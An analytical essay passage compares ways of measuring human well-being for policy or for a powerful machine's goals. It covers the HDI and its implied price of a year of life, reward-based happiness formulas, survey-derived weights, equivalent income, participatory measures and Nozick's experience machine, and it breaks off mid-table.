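The manifesto supports Hibbard's goal of happiness, but not his use of people's own expressions to measure it. In the 1995 text on HedWeb, Pearce argues that people spend much of their time trying to be happy, whatever they think they are doing, and that they find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to. Yet he calls it "untenably simplistic" to equate value with happiness, because too many plausible counterexamples exist. He predicts that the two will increasingly coincide as his programme changes people's brains. Even if he is right, we would still know little about whether happiness is a good measure for people as they are now.

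Pearce also distrusts what people say about their own minds. He writes that one part of the brain doesn't always have access to what another part is doing, so people sometimes invent explanations, and a sincere report can still be false. He thinks someone who snaps that nothing is wrong with them may be in denial, and that our descendants will see what passes for good mental health today as illness. If a woman rated her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10, Hibbard would take that as good evidence that her life is going well, but Pearce would suspect that she has never felt anything much better and doesn't know what she is missing.

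*If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, a short reply to the manifesto, argues that people truly understand suffering only while they are suffering. If so, someone who rates their whole life on a calm afternoon will probably give too little weight to its worst hours. This is a problem for life satisfaction, the measure Hibbard preferred. Pearce also doubts that there is any neutral mood from which a person can judge all the others fairly, so the moods of the scientists who design a happiness scanner may bias their judgment too.

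Pearce treats the feeling itself as the final standard for how someone feels. The person's face, voice and words are evidence of it, and a scientist with a good enough scanner might have better evidence. But the rule for turning the scanner's readings into a score would be a designed formula, because scientists would write it and apply it to other people. Hibbard cited Pearce in support of using people's expressed happiness instead of a formula, but the measure that best fits Pearce's theory is a formula with brain activity as its input.

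Hibbard and Pearce also mean different things by freedom. Hibbard wanted to trust people to judge their own interests. Pearce, in his eleventh reply, defends the right to choose one's own brain chemistry, which he considers as vital as any other freedom, and says that nobody is likely to be forced to be happy. But in his twenty-ninth reply he says a more advanced intelligence might see human adults as we see toddlers, who don't know their own interests and whom we sometimes overrule. He rejects compulsion there mainly because even a hint of it distresses people and so damages the cause. That reason would not rule out a government putting a mood-raising drug in the water supply if nobody found out.

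## The case for a designed formula, and its weak points

Most people who write formulas for well-being count how long people live, how much schooling they get and what they can afford, and leave out the feelings that Pearce wanted to measure. One large advantage of such a formula is that anyone can read it and argue with it. If a government publishes an index in which health counts twice as much as income, its opponents can demand that health count three times as much, recalculate the index and show voters the difference. Hibbard's recogniser would also have to weigh a smile against a tired voice, but voters could not find that weight among the settings of a trained program.

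A formula also measures everyone by the same standard. Two people who both rate their life satisfaction at 7 may mean different things by it, but a year of life is the same length for both. And a formula can count harms that nobody feels. Children who grow up drinking water with lead in it lose some of their ability to learn, but they have no other childhood to compare with their own and may be as cheerful as anyone. Finally, a government can't improve its score on a formula by making people content with little. Amartya Sen worried about such contentment because people who have been poor for a long time often stop wanting what they cannot get.

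### Lists of goods and capabilities

Objective list theories support a designed formula most directly. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and "practical reasonableness", by which he meant ordering one's life sensibly. He defended the value of knowledge by pointing out that anyone who seriously argues against it is offering that argument as something worth knowing. This shows at most that the arguer values some knowledge, and no similar argument works for play.

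Finnis also denied that the goods on his list share a common scale. If he is right, no one can calculate how much friendship makes up for a loss of knowledge, so someone can accept the list and reject every formula built from it.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start from what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Sen's standard example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both are short of food, but the person who fasts could eat, and Sen thinks a good account of how they are doing must include this difference. It must also recognise that people need different amounts of money to reach the same capability. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may have to spend much more than a neighbour to get to work.

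In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including living a life of normal length, moving about without fear of assault, forming attachments, playing, and taking part in political choices. She argues that a just government must bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A checklist would therefore fit her view better than an average, in which a high score for health could hide the loss of the vote.

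Sen has always declined to produce such a list. He accepts that people need lists for particular purposes, but he thinks the right list depends on the purpose and the place, and that the people concerned should choose it and its weights through public discussion. In his view, a theorist who fixed the list permanently would cut that discussion short. Nussbaum replies that an approach that doesn't specify which capabilities matter gives little guidance, since the freedom to pollute is a capability too. Her reply is fair, but it is a stronger argument for having some list than for adopting hers.

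### How the Human Development Index works

Sen nevertheless helped to create the best-known formula of this kind, the Human Development Index (HDI), which the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in 1990. Sen at first thought a single number was too crude. Haq persuaded him that only a number as crude as gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, could compete with it for public attention.

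The HDI scores countries, not individuals, from 0 to 1. It combines three component indices, for health, education and income, and each one places a country between a fixed lower bound and a fixed upper bound:

- The health index uses life expectancy at birth, with bounds of 20 and 85 years. A country halfway between them, at 52.5, scores 0.5.
- The education index averages two scores. One divides the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect by 18, and the other divides the average schooling of adults by 15.
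- The income index uses the logarithm of national income per person, adjusted for local prices, with bounds of $100 and $75,000.

The income index uses a logarithm, so equal percentage rises in income add the same amount. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds about 0.10, and so does going from $30,000 to $60,000. Income above an upper bound adds nothing.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which is the cube root of their product. Until 2010 UNDP used an ordinary average, which let a strong result in one area fully offset a weak one in another. Indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

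The newest figures, for 2025, come from the report UNDP published on 1 December 2026. They range from 0.410 for South Sudan (Zachrisen, 2026, *Global utvikling i krabbegir*) to 0.975 for Iceland. Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives India's figures, and B2B News' *New Zealand holds 17th place in UN human development rankings* (2026) gives New Zealand's.

| | India | New Zealand |
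|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | 82.4 years |
| Expected schooling of a child | 13 years | 19.2 years (counted as 18) |
| Average schooling of adults | 7.3 years | 13.1 years |
| Income per person | $10,332 | $45,462 |
| Health index | 0.808 | 0.960 |
| Education index | 0.604 | 0.937 |
| Income index | 0.701 | 0.924 |
| Published HDI | 0.700 | 0.941 |

Multiplying India's three indices gives about 0.342, whose cube root is 0.699. The same calculation for New Zealand gives 0.940. Both results are within 0.001 of the published scores, and the gaps come from rounding in the inputs.

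### The price of a year of life

A formula that includes both income and life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them, whether or not its designers wanted one. If education stays the same, the Human Development Index (HDI) stays the same as long as the product of the health and income indices does. A small percentage rise in one index therefore offsets an equal percentage fall in the other.

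Write L for life expectancy and Y for income per person. An extra year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20), which for India is 1/52.5, or 1.9%. Losing a dollar of income lowers the income index by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the annual income per person that the index trades for one year of life expectancy:

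Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

For India this is 10,332 × 4.638 / 52.5, or about $910. For New Zealand it is 45,462 × 6.119 / 62.4, or about $4,460, nearly five times as much.

These rates are exact only for small changes, but they are nearly right for a whole year of life expectancy. A policy that cut India's life expectancy by a year and raised everyone's annual income by $1,000 would very slightly raise the country's HDI. In New Zealand, the extra income would have to be almost $4,800.

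The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) drew attention to these rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. His most striking example was Zimbabwe, where the 2010 index valued an extra year of life at about 51 cents of annual income, less than 0.3% of the country's average income. He blamed the new geometric mean. A year of life would be worth about 10% of income in every country under an ordinary average with today's bounds. Under the geometric mean, its value approaches zero as income nears the lower bound, because a few more cents then raise the income index by a large percentage. A very poor country's score could therefore rise with a little economic growth even if its hospitals collapsed.

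Ravallion also thought the index valued schooling far too highly. On the 2025 figures, one more year of average adult schooling in India is worth about $2,640 of annual income, nearly three times as much as a year of life.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi (2011), who worked on the 2010 index, replied in *The HDI 2010* that these figures are not prices of life. In their view, the HDI measures capabilities, not everything a society should maximise. A dollar adds more to a poor person's capabilities than to a rich person's, so for the poor it takes fewer dollars to match the contribution of a year of life.

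The reply works fairly well for India and New Zealand. A year of life is worth about 9% of income in one and 10% in the other, so most of the fivefold gap reflects the difference in income. The reply doesn't justify the Zimbabwean figure, which depended heavily on a lower bound of $163 when the country's income was about $176. UNDP has since moved the bound to $100, which would have raised the 51 cents to roughly $3.70, still only 2% of income. The reply also assumes that nobody uses the HDI as a target. A government trying to raise its score would trade lives for income at these rates, whatever the designers intended.

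### Measures beyond GDP

UNDP has kept the HDI simple and put other concerns into separate indices. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, and a pilot index of planetary hazards. On the nature index, countries with low HDI scores average 0.62, almost the same as the 0.61 average for countries with very high scores. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

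Other parts of the United Nations are working on a broader measure to replace GDP as the main sign of progress. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres to set up an expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators that any country could use. He appointed the group in May 2025, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. Under the Pact's timetable, the group was due to present its results during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026, and governments would then negotiate what to do with the recommendations.

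Some of what these projects measure is not well-being as philosophers use the term. UNDP publishes a version of the HDI that deducts points for carbon emissions and material use. B2B News reports that this adjustment lowers New Zealand's score from 0.941 to 0.731 and drops Norway 51 places. Norway's emissions do not make Norwegians' own lives worse, since most of the harm falls on other people, many of them not yet born. An index that combines well-being with harm to others can be useful to a government, but it no longer measures how well anyone's life is going.

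### A formula for happiness itself

A designer who thinks happiness is what matters can try to write a formula for happiness instead. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) proposed one for machines that learn from reward. It set aside whether such a machine is conscious. It also did not equate the machine's happiness with its reward, because adding the same amount to every reward would make the machine "happier" without changing its task.

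One designed formula defines happiness as reward relative to expectation. At each step, a learning agent has an estimate of the total reward still to come, with later rewards discounted. Its happiness is the reward it has just received, plus its new (discounted) estimate, minus its old estimate. Reinforcement learning already uses this number, called the temporal difference error, to correct the agent's estimates.

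Daswani and Leike illustrate the idea with Mary, who is relaxed on a flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. Then she hears that the engines have failed. Suppose she had expected 10 units of future reward, the drink is worth 1, and she now expects 2. Her happiness is 1 + 2 − 10 = −7. Suppose instead that Mary is terrified of flying and had expected a crash all along, so her estimate falls only from 2 to 1.5. Her happiness is then 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. Because of the drink, the formula counts her as happy even though the engines have failed.

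Under the formula, an agent is happy when it does better than it expected, whether through luck or pessimism. Luck averages out, so an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is. This resembles the hedonic treadmill, and Daswani and Leike count it in the formula's favour. But lowering an agent's expectations can also raise its happiness. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and the agent's estimate of the future is stuck at −10. Even with a reward of 0, its happiness at every step is 0 − 9 + 10 = 1.

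Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not act sensibly, and that pessimism can also make an agent less happy. In one of their examples, an agent must accept a single loss of 1 to reach a place where it can gain 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never tries, while a more optimistic one takes the loss and is then happy for many steps, until it learns to expect the 2. They conclude that one should leave the learning method alone and ask which environment would make the agent happy.

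People who learn what to expect stay happy only if their circumstances keep exceeding their expectations. A government rewarded for their happiness would find it much easier to lower those expectations than to keep exceeding them. A designed formula is meant to avoid rewarding this, but it succeeds only if its inputs are facts, such as years of schooling, that do not depend on what people have come to expect.

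The formula does not compare agents well either. Daswani and Leike wanted it to, but the size of an agent's happiness depends on the scale of its rewards, so only whether it is positive or negative means much. There is also no strong evidence that the formula describes people. They tested it on data from a smartphone game in which people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Across 17,658 players, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, while adding up recent rewards gave 0.59. Players' expected winnings were close to zero, so the two theories made similar predictions, and Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

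### Weights, omissions and paternalism

The most common complaint about designed formulas is that their weights are arbitrary. The HDI weights its three components equally, though no theory of well-being requires this. India's score of 0.700, exactly on the threshold, put it in UNDP's "high human development" category for the first time. If education counted for half the index and the other two components for a quarter each, India would score about 0.67 and miss the category. It would score about 0.73 and qualify if health counted for half instead.

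Sen's work suggests, as a partial reply, that many comparisons don't need exact weights. New Zealand is ahead of India on life expectancy, income and both measures of schooling, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But this doesn't help with most policy choices, which involve giving up some of one thing for another. Defenders can add that GDP also has weights, which are market prices, and that someone who rates their life at 7 is also weighing health against money without saying how. Designers can also ask the public for the weights, which answers part of the complaint.

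Omissions are harder to deal with. The HDI doesn't measure friendship, safety or political freedom, so a country loses no points for jailing journalists. It also leaves out inequality in the things it measures. According to Open Magazine, UNDP estimates that inequality lowers India's score by 30% and New Zealand's by 8.4%. A designer can always add another component, but each one needs a weight, and a formula with forty components loses much of the clarity that made it appealing. Publishing several short indices side by side, as UNDP does, is probably the best compromise for readers, though it would be less useful for a machine that needs a single reward.

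Critics call a formula paternalistic because it judges people by someone else's idea of a good life. A lawyer who gives up her practice to keep goats lowers her score on any index that includes income, even if she had wanted to do it for twenty years. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. The lawyer could go back to the law, so by Nussbaum's standard she has lost nothing. This answer is good in principle, but it is hard to apply. Statisticians can easily record what the lawyer earns, but they would have to guess what she could have earned, so most indices measure what people actually have.

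### Whether people can write down what they value

Even if all these objections hold, a careful enough designer might still get the formula right. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that this is much harder than it looks, because people do not know their own values well enough to write them down.

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine a Golem Genie, an unstoppable being that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and then enforce them literally throughout the universe forever. Philosophers have found repugnant consequences in every moral theory so far, so the reader would have good reason to panic. They think the designer of a very powerful machine would be in the same position.

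Muehlhauser and Helm draw their evidence mostly from psychology. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man his chosen photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the other one. Very few men noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite a patient whose surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of his brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up and explained that he wanted a drink. His left hemisphere, which produced the explanation, had not seen the word. They also cite studies in which smells affected moral judgements, and brain research suggesting that habit and deliberate planning involve separate valuations of the same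 action, which sometimes conflict.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion they draw from it. A snap choice between two strangers' faces matters little to anyone, and a man who can't explain that choice may still know that he wants his children to live. The findings on smell have not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled experiments on disgust and moral judgement and found a small effect that vanished once they corrected for unpublished results. The disagreement between habit and planning is more of a problem for a designer, who must still decide which of the two the formula should follow.

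A defender of formulas can accept the experiments showing that people explain their preferences badly, because a formula needs only a list of what matters and rough weights. However, the weights are the easiest part to get wrong. Most people would say that health and education both matter, but hardly anyone could say whether a year of schooling is worth three years of life, as the HDI comes close to implying for India.

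In 2012, Hibbard used the argument to support having machines learn people's values from data about them instead of from a written description. It fits with his earlier comparison between laws for machines and expert systems. But Muehlhauser and Helm distrust learning from examples too. They repeat a story about an army that trained a program to spot tanks in photographs but found that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but image classifiers do make this kind of mistake, and a program that learned happiness from faces could too.

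Muehlhauser and Helm suggest working out what people would value if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. Someone who craves cake but wishes she didn't would then count as not wanting it. They hope values corrected this way would be simpler and more consistent, and so easier to give to a machine. They admit that nobody knows which method of correction to use, whose values to start from, or how far different people's values would converge. Someone would still have to write the rule for correcting values, and that rule would shape the result as much as any weight in the HDI.

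A simpler reply from defenders of formulas is that ordinary institutions can improve a formula that starts out wrong. The genie would have enforced the 1990 version of the HDI for ever, whereas UNDP replaced the index's ordinary average after twenty years and later lowered the income bound that had made Zimbabwe's figure so extreme.

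## Formulas whose weights come from the people being measured

Hibbard offered a choice between a formula and people's own happiness, but a formula can also take its weights from the people it measures. An economist can list the things that might make a life go well, ask people how much of one they would give up for another, and use the answers as weights. The formula is still an explicit rule that anyone can check, but no expert has to decide how many years of schooling are worth a year of life. Hibbard's 2012 redesign also relies on ratings by individual people.

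### Choosing between imaginary lives

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot (2014) tried this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They modeled their method on how statisticians measure growth in consumption. Statisticians weight each product by its price, because the price people pay for rice or a train ride shows roughly what a little more of it is worth to them. Friendship and a clear conscience have no prices, so the economists asked people to make hypothetical choices instead.

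They first compiled 136 "aspects" of well-being from existing surveys and the work of psychologists, economists and philosophers, including Nussbaum. Of these, 113 concern a person's own life, such as "your health", and 23 concern society, such as equality of opportunity. They split religion into 15 aspects that people without a religion might also value, such as having people around who share one's beliefs.

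In December 2011 the researchers gave American adults an online survey with 30 choices each. In a typical choice, respondents imagined a personal decision between two options whose effects would last four years. A computer picked two, three, four or six aspects at random, and the screen showed which option was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher on each. One option might bring much better health and the other much more fun, with everything else equal. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. The main analysis covers 4,608 people and leaves out anyone who finished in under eight minutes, because the fastest respondents seemed to pay little attention.

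The economists coded each answer on a scale from −1 to 1 and used a regression to estimate how much each aspect affected it. The weight is 0.42 for health and 0.12 for fun and play. If one option is much higher on health and the other is much higher on fun, the predicted answer is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30 in favour of the first option, about halfway between preferring it slightly and preferring it somewhat. To track how someone's life is changing, a government would multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results.

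| Aspect | Weight in personal choices | Weight in policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good person and living by your values | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 0.23 |
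| Fun and play | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Rating of your life on a ladder from worst to best | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In the policy votes, respondents imagined a national vote on measures that would change an aspect for everyone in the country. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power got the largest weight, 0.39, while the total size of the economy got 0.12.

Happiness and life satisfaction matter to these people, but other things matter at least as much. Among the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of choice, life satisfaction ranked 11th in the personal choices and feeling happy ranked 39th. A machine that followed Hibbard's preference for life satisfaction would neglect some things that people say they would choose over it.

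Researchers often use a ladder question and a life satisfaction question for much the same purpose, yet life satisfaction got more than three times the ladder's weight. The economists suspect that some respondents thought the ladder was about their position relative to other people. If so, the people who word the list influence the weights a good deal without choosing them. Respondents could give an aspect no weight, but they couldn't add one that the economists had missed, and the economists had read only sources in English.

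Aspects of well-being can also overlap. Someone who finds life more worthwhile will probably also be more satisfied with it, so an index that includes both may count the same improvement twice. The economists propose a test for this. Suppose a small rise in life satisfaction is worth 3 units to someone and a small rise in worthwhileness is worth 2, but both together are worth only 4. The two aspects then overlap by 1 unit, and an index that added their separate values would exaggerate the improvement.

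The weights are also reliable only for fairly small changes. A nurse who sleeps well might trade half an hour of sleep for extra pay, but weights based on that choice would be badly wrong if she were sleeping only four hours a night.

### When two people choose differently

Suppose two nurses, Ruth and Omar, score their health and their free time from 0 to 100. Ruth would choose 3 more points of health over 5 more points of free time, but she would choose 7 more points of free time over 3 more points of health. So a point of health is worth between 1.7 and 2.3 points of free time to her, or about 2. Omar makes the same choices with health and free time swapped, so a point of free time is worth about 2 points of health to him.

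Their hospital moves them both to a night shift, which raises each person's free time by 6 points and lowers their health by 4.

| | Weight on health | Weight on free time | Effect of the night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 1 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Omar | 1 | 2 | 12 − 4 = +8 |
| Average weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 − 6 = +3 |

The night shift leaves Ruth worse off by her own weights and Omar better off by his. An index using average weights would rate the shift as good for both. The 2014 survey pooled its respondents this way because each had answered too few questions to give reliable personal weights. Its designers say governments should not do the same.

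Even with personal weights, the hospital can't decide what to do by adding Ruth's −2 to Omar's +8, because a person's choices reveal only the ratio between their weights. If both of Ruth's weights were ten times as large, she would make the same choices, but her loss would be 20, more than Omar's gain. The four economists suggest expressing everyone's gains in a common unit such as dollars or hours. Dollars would tend to favour the rich, who can afford to pay more for the same improvement.

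The economists compared liberal and conservative respondents on 131 aspects in the policy votes. Liberals gave the most weight to the condition of animals, nature and the environment, which came near the bottom for conservatives. Conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children near the top, while liberals ranked it near the bottom. Pooled weights would follow whichever group had more members in the sample, so using a formula with weights from the public can still impose some people's values on others.

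### Family, money and health

Some of the same economists have since run a more precise survey. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, asked people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 126 aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100. Participants then chose between changes to their own ratings. For example, someone who had rated their health at 58 might have to choose between raising it to 62 and raising their sense of purpose by 6 points. The main estimates come from about 574,000 choices by 896 people.

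Aspects related to family, money and health had the highest weights. Parents valued one more point of their children's health as much as about 67 points of an average aspect, and one more point of their own life satisfaction as much as about 2. At those rates, a one-point fall in a child's health would cancel out a rise of more than 30 points in a parent's life satisfaction.

Such a weight probably does not measure the parent's own well-being. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers distinguish between what people prefer and what is good for them, but expect the difference to be small in their surveys. It is probably not small here, because a mother who would give up almost anything for her daughter's health is mostly thinking of her daughter. If a government added up everyone's index, the health of a girl with two parents would count three times, once for her and once for each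 parent, while an orphan's would count only once.

Respondents may also have given answers that made them look good. They ranked having a higher income than others near the bottom, as respondents had ranked social status and power over others in 2011, although plenty of evidence suggests that people care about status. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to judge whether someone would play down wanting each aspect because openly wanting it might look bad. These judgements explained about 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the weights, and correcting for them barely changed the ranking. The 2014 paper had partly defended such answers on the grounds that they may reflect the preferences people would like to have. That may be a good reason to use them to guide policy, but it makes them a worse guide to how people feel about their lives as they are.

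By June 2026, Benjamin and colleagues had revised the paper's abstract. It now mentions a range of estimates, from those that take people's answers at face value to those that probably overcorrect for the wish to look good. In the 2025 version, they suggested that current theories may overemphasise the standard measures, happiness and life satisfaction, but they now call both important while still putting family, money and health first.

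The later survey also weakens the case for one shortcut. In 2014 the economists had hoped that a government could sort people into types, perhaps by age or sex, and estimate one set of weights for each type. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's weights varied a great deal, but far more within such groups than between them. The hospital could infer little about how Ruth values her free time from knowing that she is a woman of 45 on a middling income. It would have to ask her, and probably ask her again later, because for many aspects of well-being, people who have less of something give it more weight.

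### Equivalent income

A group of European economists instead uses money to compare people who want different things. For Ruth and Omar, they would look for the amount that makes the two nurses' situations comparable. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, in *What good is happiness?*, start from respect for people's judgements about their own lives, which they take to mean that a government should go by how people rank possible lives and ignore the level of satisfaction they report.

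Their measure is equivalent income. Fleurbaey (2016), in *Equivalent income*, sets everything except income at a reference level, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, in those conditions, would be just as good for them as their actual situation.

Suppose Clara and Dev each earn $30,000 a year and have the same back pain. Clara, who used to hike every weekend, would be equally well off on $18,000 without the pain. Dev, who would rather read, would need $27,000. Fay is healthy and earns $25,000, but she is a roofer and would accept back pain like theirs only if her income rose to $40,000.

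| | Actual income | Health | Life satisfaction | Equivalent income, reference good health | Equivalent income, reference back pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | $30,000 | Back pain | 8 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Dev | $30,000 | Back pain | 5 | $27,000 | $30,000 |
| Fay | $25,000 | Good | 6 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

If good health is the reference, Clara is the worst off of the three, although she reports the highest satisfaction. She may have got used to the pain. Suppose she also rated her life at 8 before her back trouble began, when she earned the same salary. Her satisfaction score would then show no loss, but she would give up $12,000 a year to have a healthy back again. She therefore judges that her life has become worse, and her equivalent income reflects the loss.

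This difference also appears in real data. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Happiness, equivalent incomes and respect for individual preferences*, compared the measures using Russian surveys from 1995 to 2003. They found that different groups were worst off by equivalent income, household spending and reported well-being, so a government trying to help the worst off would have helped different people depending on its measure.

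Equivalent income has an advantage over the index in the previous example, because it puts everyone on one scale without assuming that Clara's 8 and Dev's 5 mean the same thing. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert point out that it needs only each person's ranking of possible lives, and that it can still give priority to the worse off. But the scale depends on the reference. In the table, Fay is worse off than Dev if the reference is good health and much better off than him if it is back pain, and neither of them chose the reference. Good health seems the more natural choice, because any two healthy people can then be ranked by income alone, but someone still has to choose a reference for every other aspect, including family size and the quality of the environment.

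Researchers also need to find out people's preferences. They could ask Clara directly, but few people have thought about what income would make up for a bad back. They can instead infer the answer from satisfaction surveys. If good health and a doubling of income each go with one extra point of satisfaction, then $30,000 in poor health is about as good as $15,000 in good health. A person who gives high numbers to everything won't distort this much, because the method uses differences between scores, not their levels. But it assumes that people prefer whatever raises their satisfaction, which the American surveys give some reason to doubt.

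These estimates usually need data from many people, so individual differences can disappear. *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, a study of the European Union, estimated the preferences of a "representative EU citizen" and applied them to everyone. Clara and Dev would then have the same equivalent income, and the measure would lose much of the respect for individual judgement that justified it. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2026), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, review methods for finding out people's preferences and still see considerable room for improvement.

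### Letting people write the measure

In all these surveys, economists wrote the questions and other people answered them. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues would call this a "social planner perspective" (*Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, 2022). The planner is an imaginary benevolent official who stands outside society and tries to maximise everyone's welfare, ideally measured as a single number. For example, the economist Paul Frijters and his co-authors have proposed ranking all possible policies by how much happiness they produce per pound. Citizens take part by electing the government and reporting how satisfied they are.

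Fabian and colleagues see some merit in this. It makes waste easier to spot, and it helped end "scared straight" programmes, which people believed kept young offenders out of trouble until a randomised trial found that they increased crime. But they argue that the concept of well-being involves value judgements, so experts who define it are making political decisions without a mandate. They prefer a "citizen perspective", in which the people a policy affects help decide what well-being means, how to measure it and what to do about it.

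In 2010 and 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people what mattered to them, to help it choose national measures of well-being. Susan Oman, who studied the exercise, found that the office almost entirely overlooked what people had written in their own words and relied on tick-boxes whose labels experts had chosen. Fabian and colleagues don't think consulting the public is enough. They recommend "coproduction", in which citizens, the staff who deliver a service and academics share the decisions. The academics can point out that a measure is inconsistent, but they have no veto.

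Some of them tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. They began with a broad survey of what mattered to people, and a working group then discussed the results in depth. They held a workshop to gather comments from others with a stake in the measure, and used a second survey to check the outcome with a wider group. The charity's staff warned that long questionnaires would put off people desperate for help. People who had lived with hardship questioned the use of life satisfaction scales. One woman said she had once thought the domestic abuse she suffered was normal, and so not something to be dissatisfied about.

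Her remark is a serious objection to measuring well-being by life satisfaction, but it also counts against the other two methods. If an economist had asked her at the time how much income she would give up for a home without abuse, she might have named a small sum. The 2014 survey would have had the same problem, since a person who thinks mistreatment is normal may put little weight on freedom from it. Such adaptive preferences can distort people's trade-offs as well as their contentment. Discussion can help, because people hear from others who have left similar situations. However, it also lets confident speakers and well-prepared academics change what the others want, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which happened.

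The measure also applies to people who didn't help write it. For someone who asks Turn2us for help next year, it is a designed formula, because other people wrote the questions. They may still have good reason to trust it more than a ministry's formula, since some of the people who helped write it had been in financial hardship themselves.

The clearest drawback of this approach is that its results can't be compared across communities. Indigenous Australians who worked with the researchers Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu on a measure of well-being included how good the fishing had recently been at local water holes. That question works very well there but would be useless in central London. A charity can use its own measure to see whether its clients are doing better than last year, but a finance ministry can't use two such measures to decide which of two communities needs the money more.

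Fabian and colleagues accept this drawback for local services and leave the planner a larger role in matters such as national statistics and defence. They also think participation is worth the time and expense mainly when a decision has large effects or raises difficult ethical questions, as when a citizens' assembly helped Ireland to repeal its constitutional ban on abortion. In the long run they hope to build a national index by combining local measures into regional ones and keeping the items that communities share. But the fishing item would probably be dropped the first time measures were combined, and somebody would still have to set the weights on the remaining items.

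## Whether happiness is well-being, and whether measuring it respects freedom

When people set the weights themselves, they give considerable weight to things other than their own happiness. Hedonists about well-being can reply that health, money and friends matter to people because these things usually make them happy. Testing this would require offering people the happiness without the things, which is possible only in a thought experiment.

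### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described such an offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They feel exactly as they would if they were writing a great poem or making a friend, and have no idea that none of it is happening. Every two years they come out to choose their next experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers Nozick's 1989 version, in which people plug in for life. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone who wants one, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

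Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. If refusing is better for them, how well a life goes can't depend only on how it feels from the inside.

The argument also counts against life satisfaction, the measure Hibbard preferred. A woman in the tank who believes she is a celebrated poet with a loving family would probably give her life a sincere rating of 10 out of 10.

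People's refusal doesn't prove them right. Most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that contact with reality matters to so many people because it is good for them. That inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and experimenters have found some plausible alternatives.

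### Reality or the familiar life

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year university students different versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those who chose reality had refused to accept part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had resisted the story or added to it, compared with 39% of other people. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, had already warned that readers start to wonder about power failures and sadistic operators. He thought a choice in such a strange world might reveal little about how people think their lives should go in this one.

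People may also dislike leaving the life they have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested for this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and to say whether they would go back to their real life. Basil Smith later ran a similar experiment with a more varied group in two countries.

| Story | Chose reality |
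|---|---|
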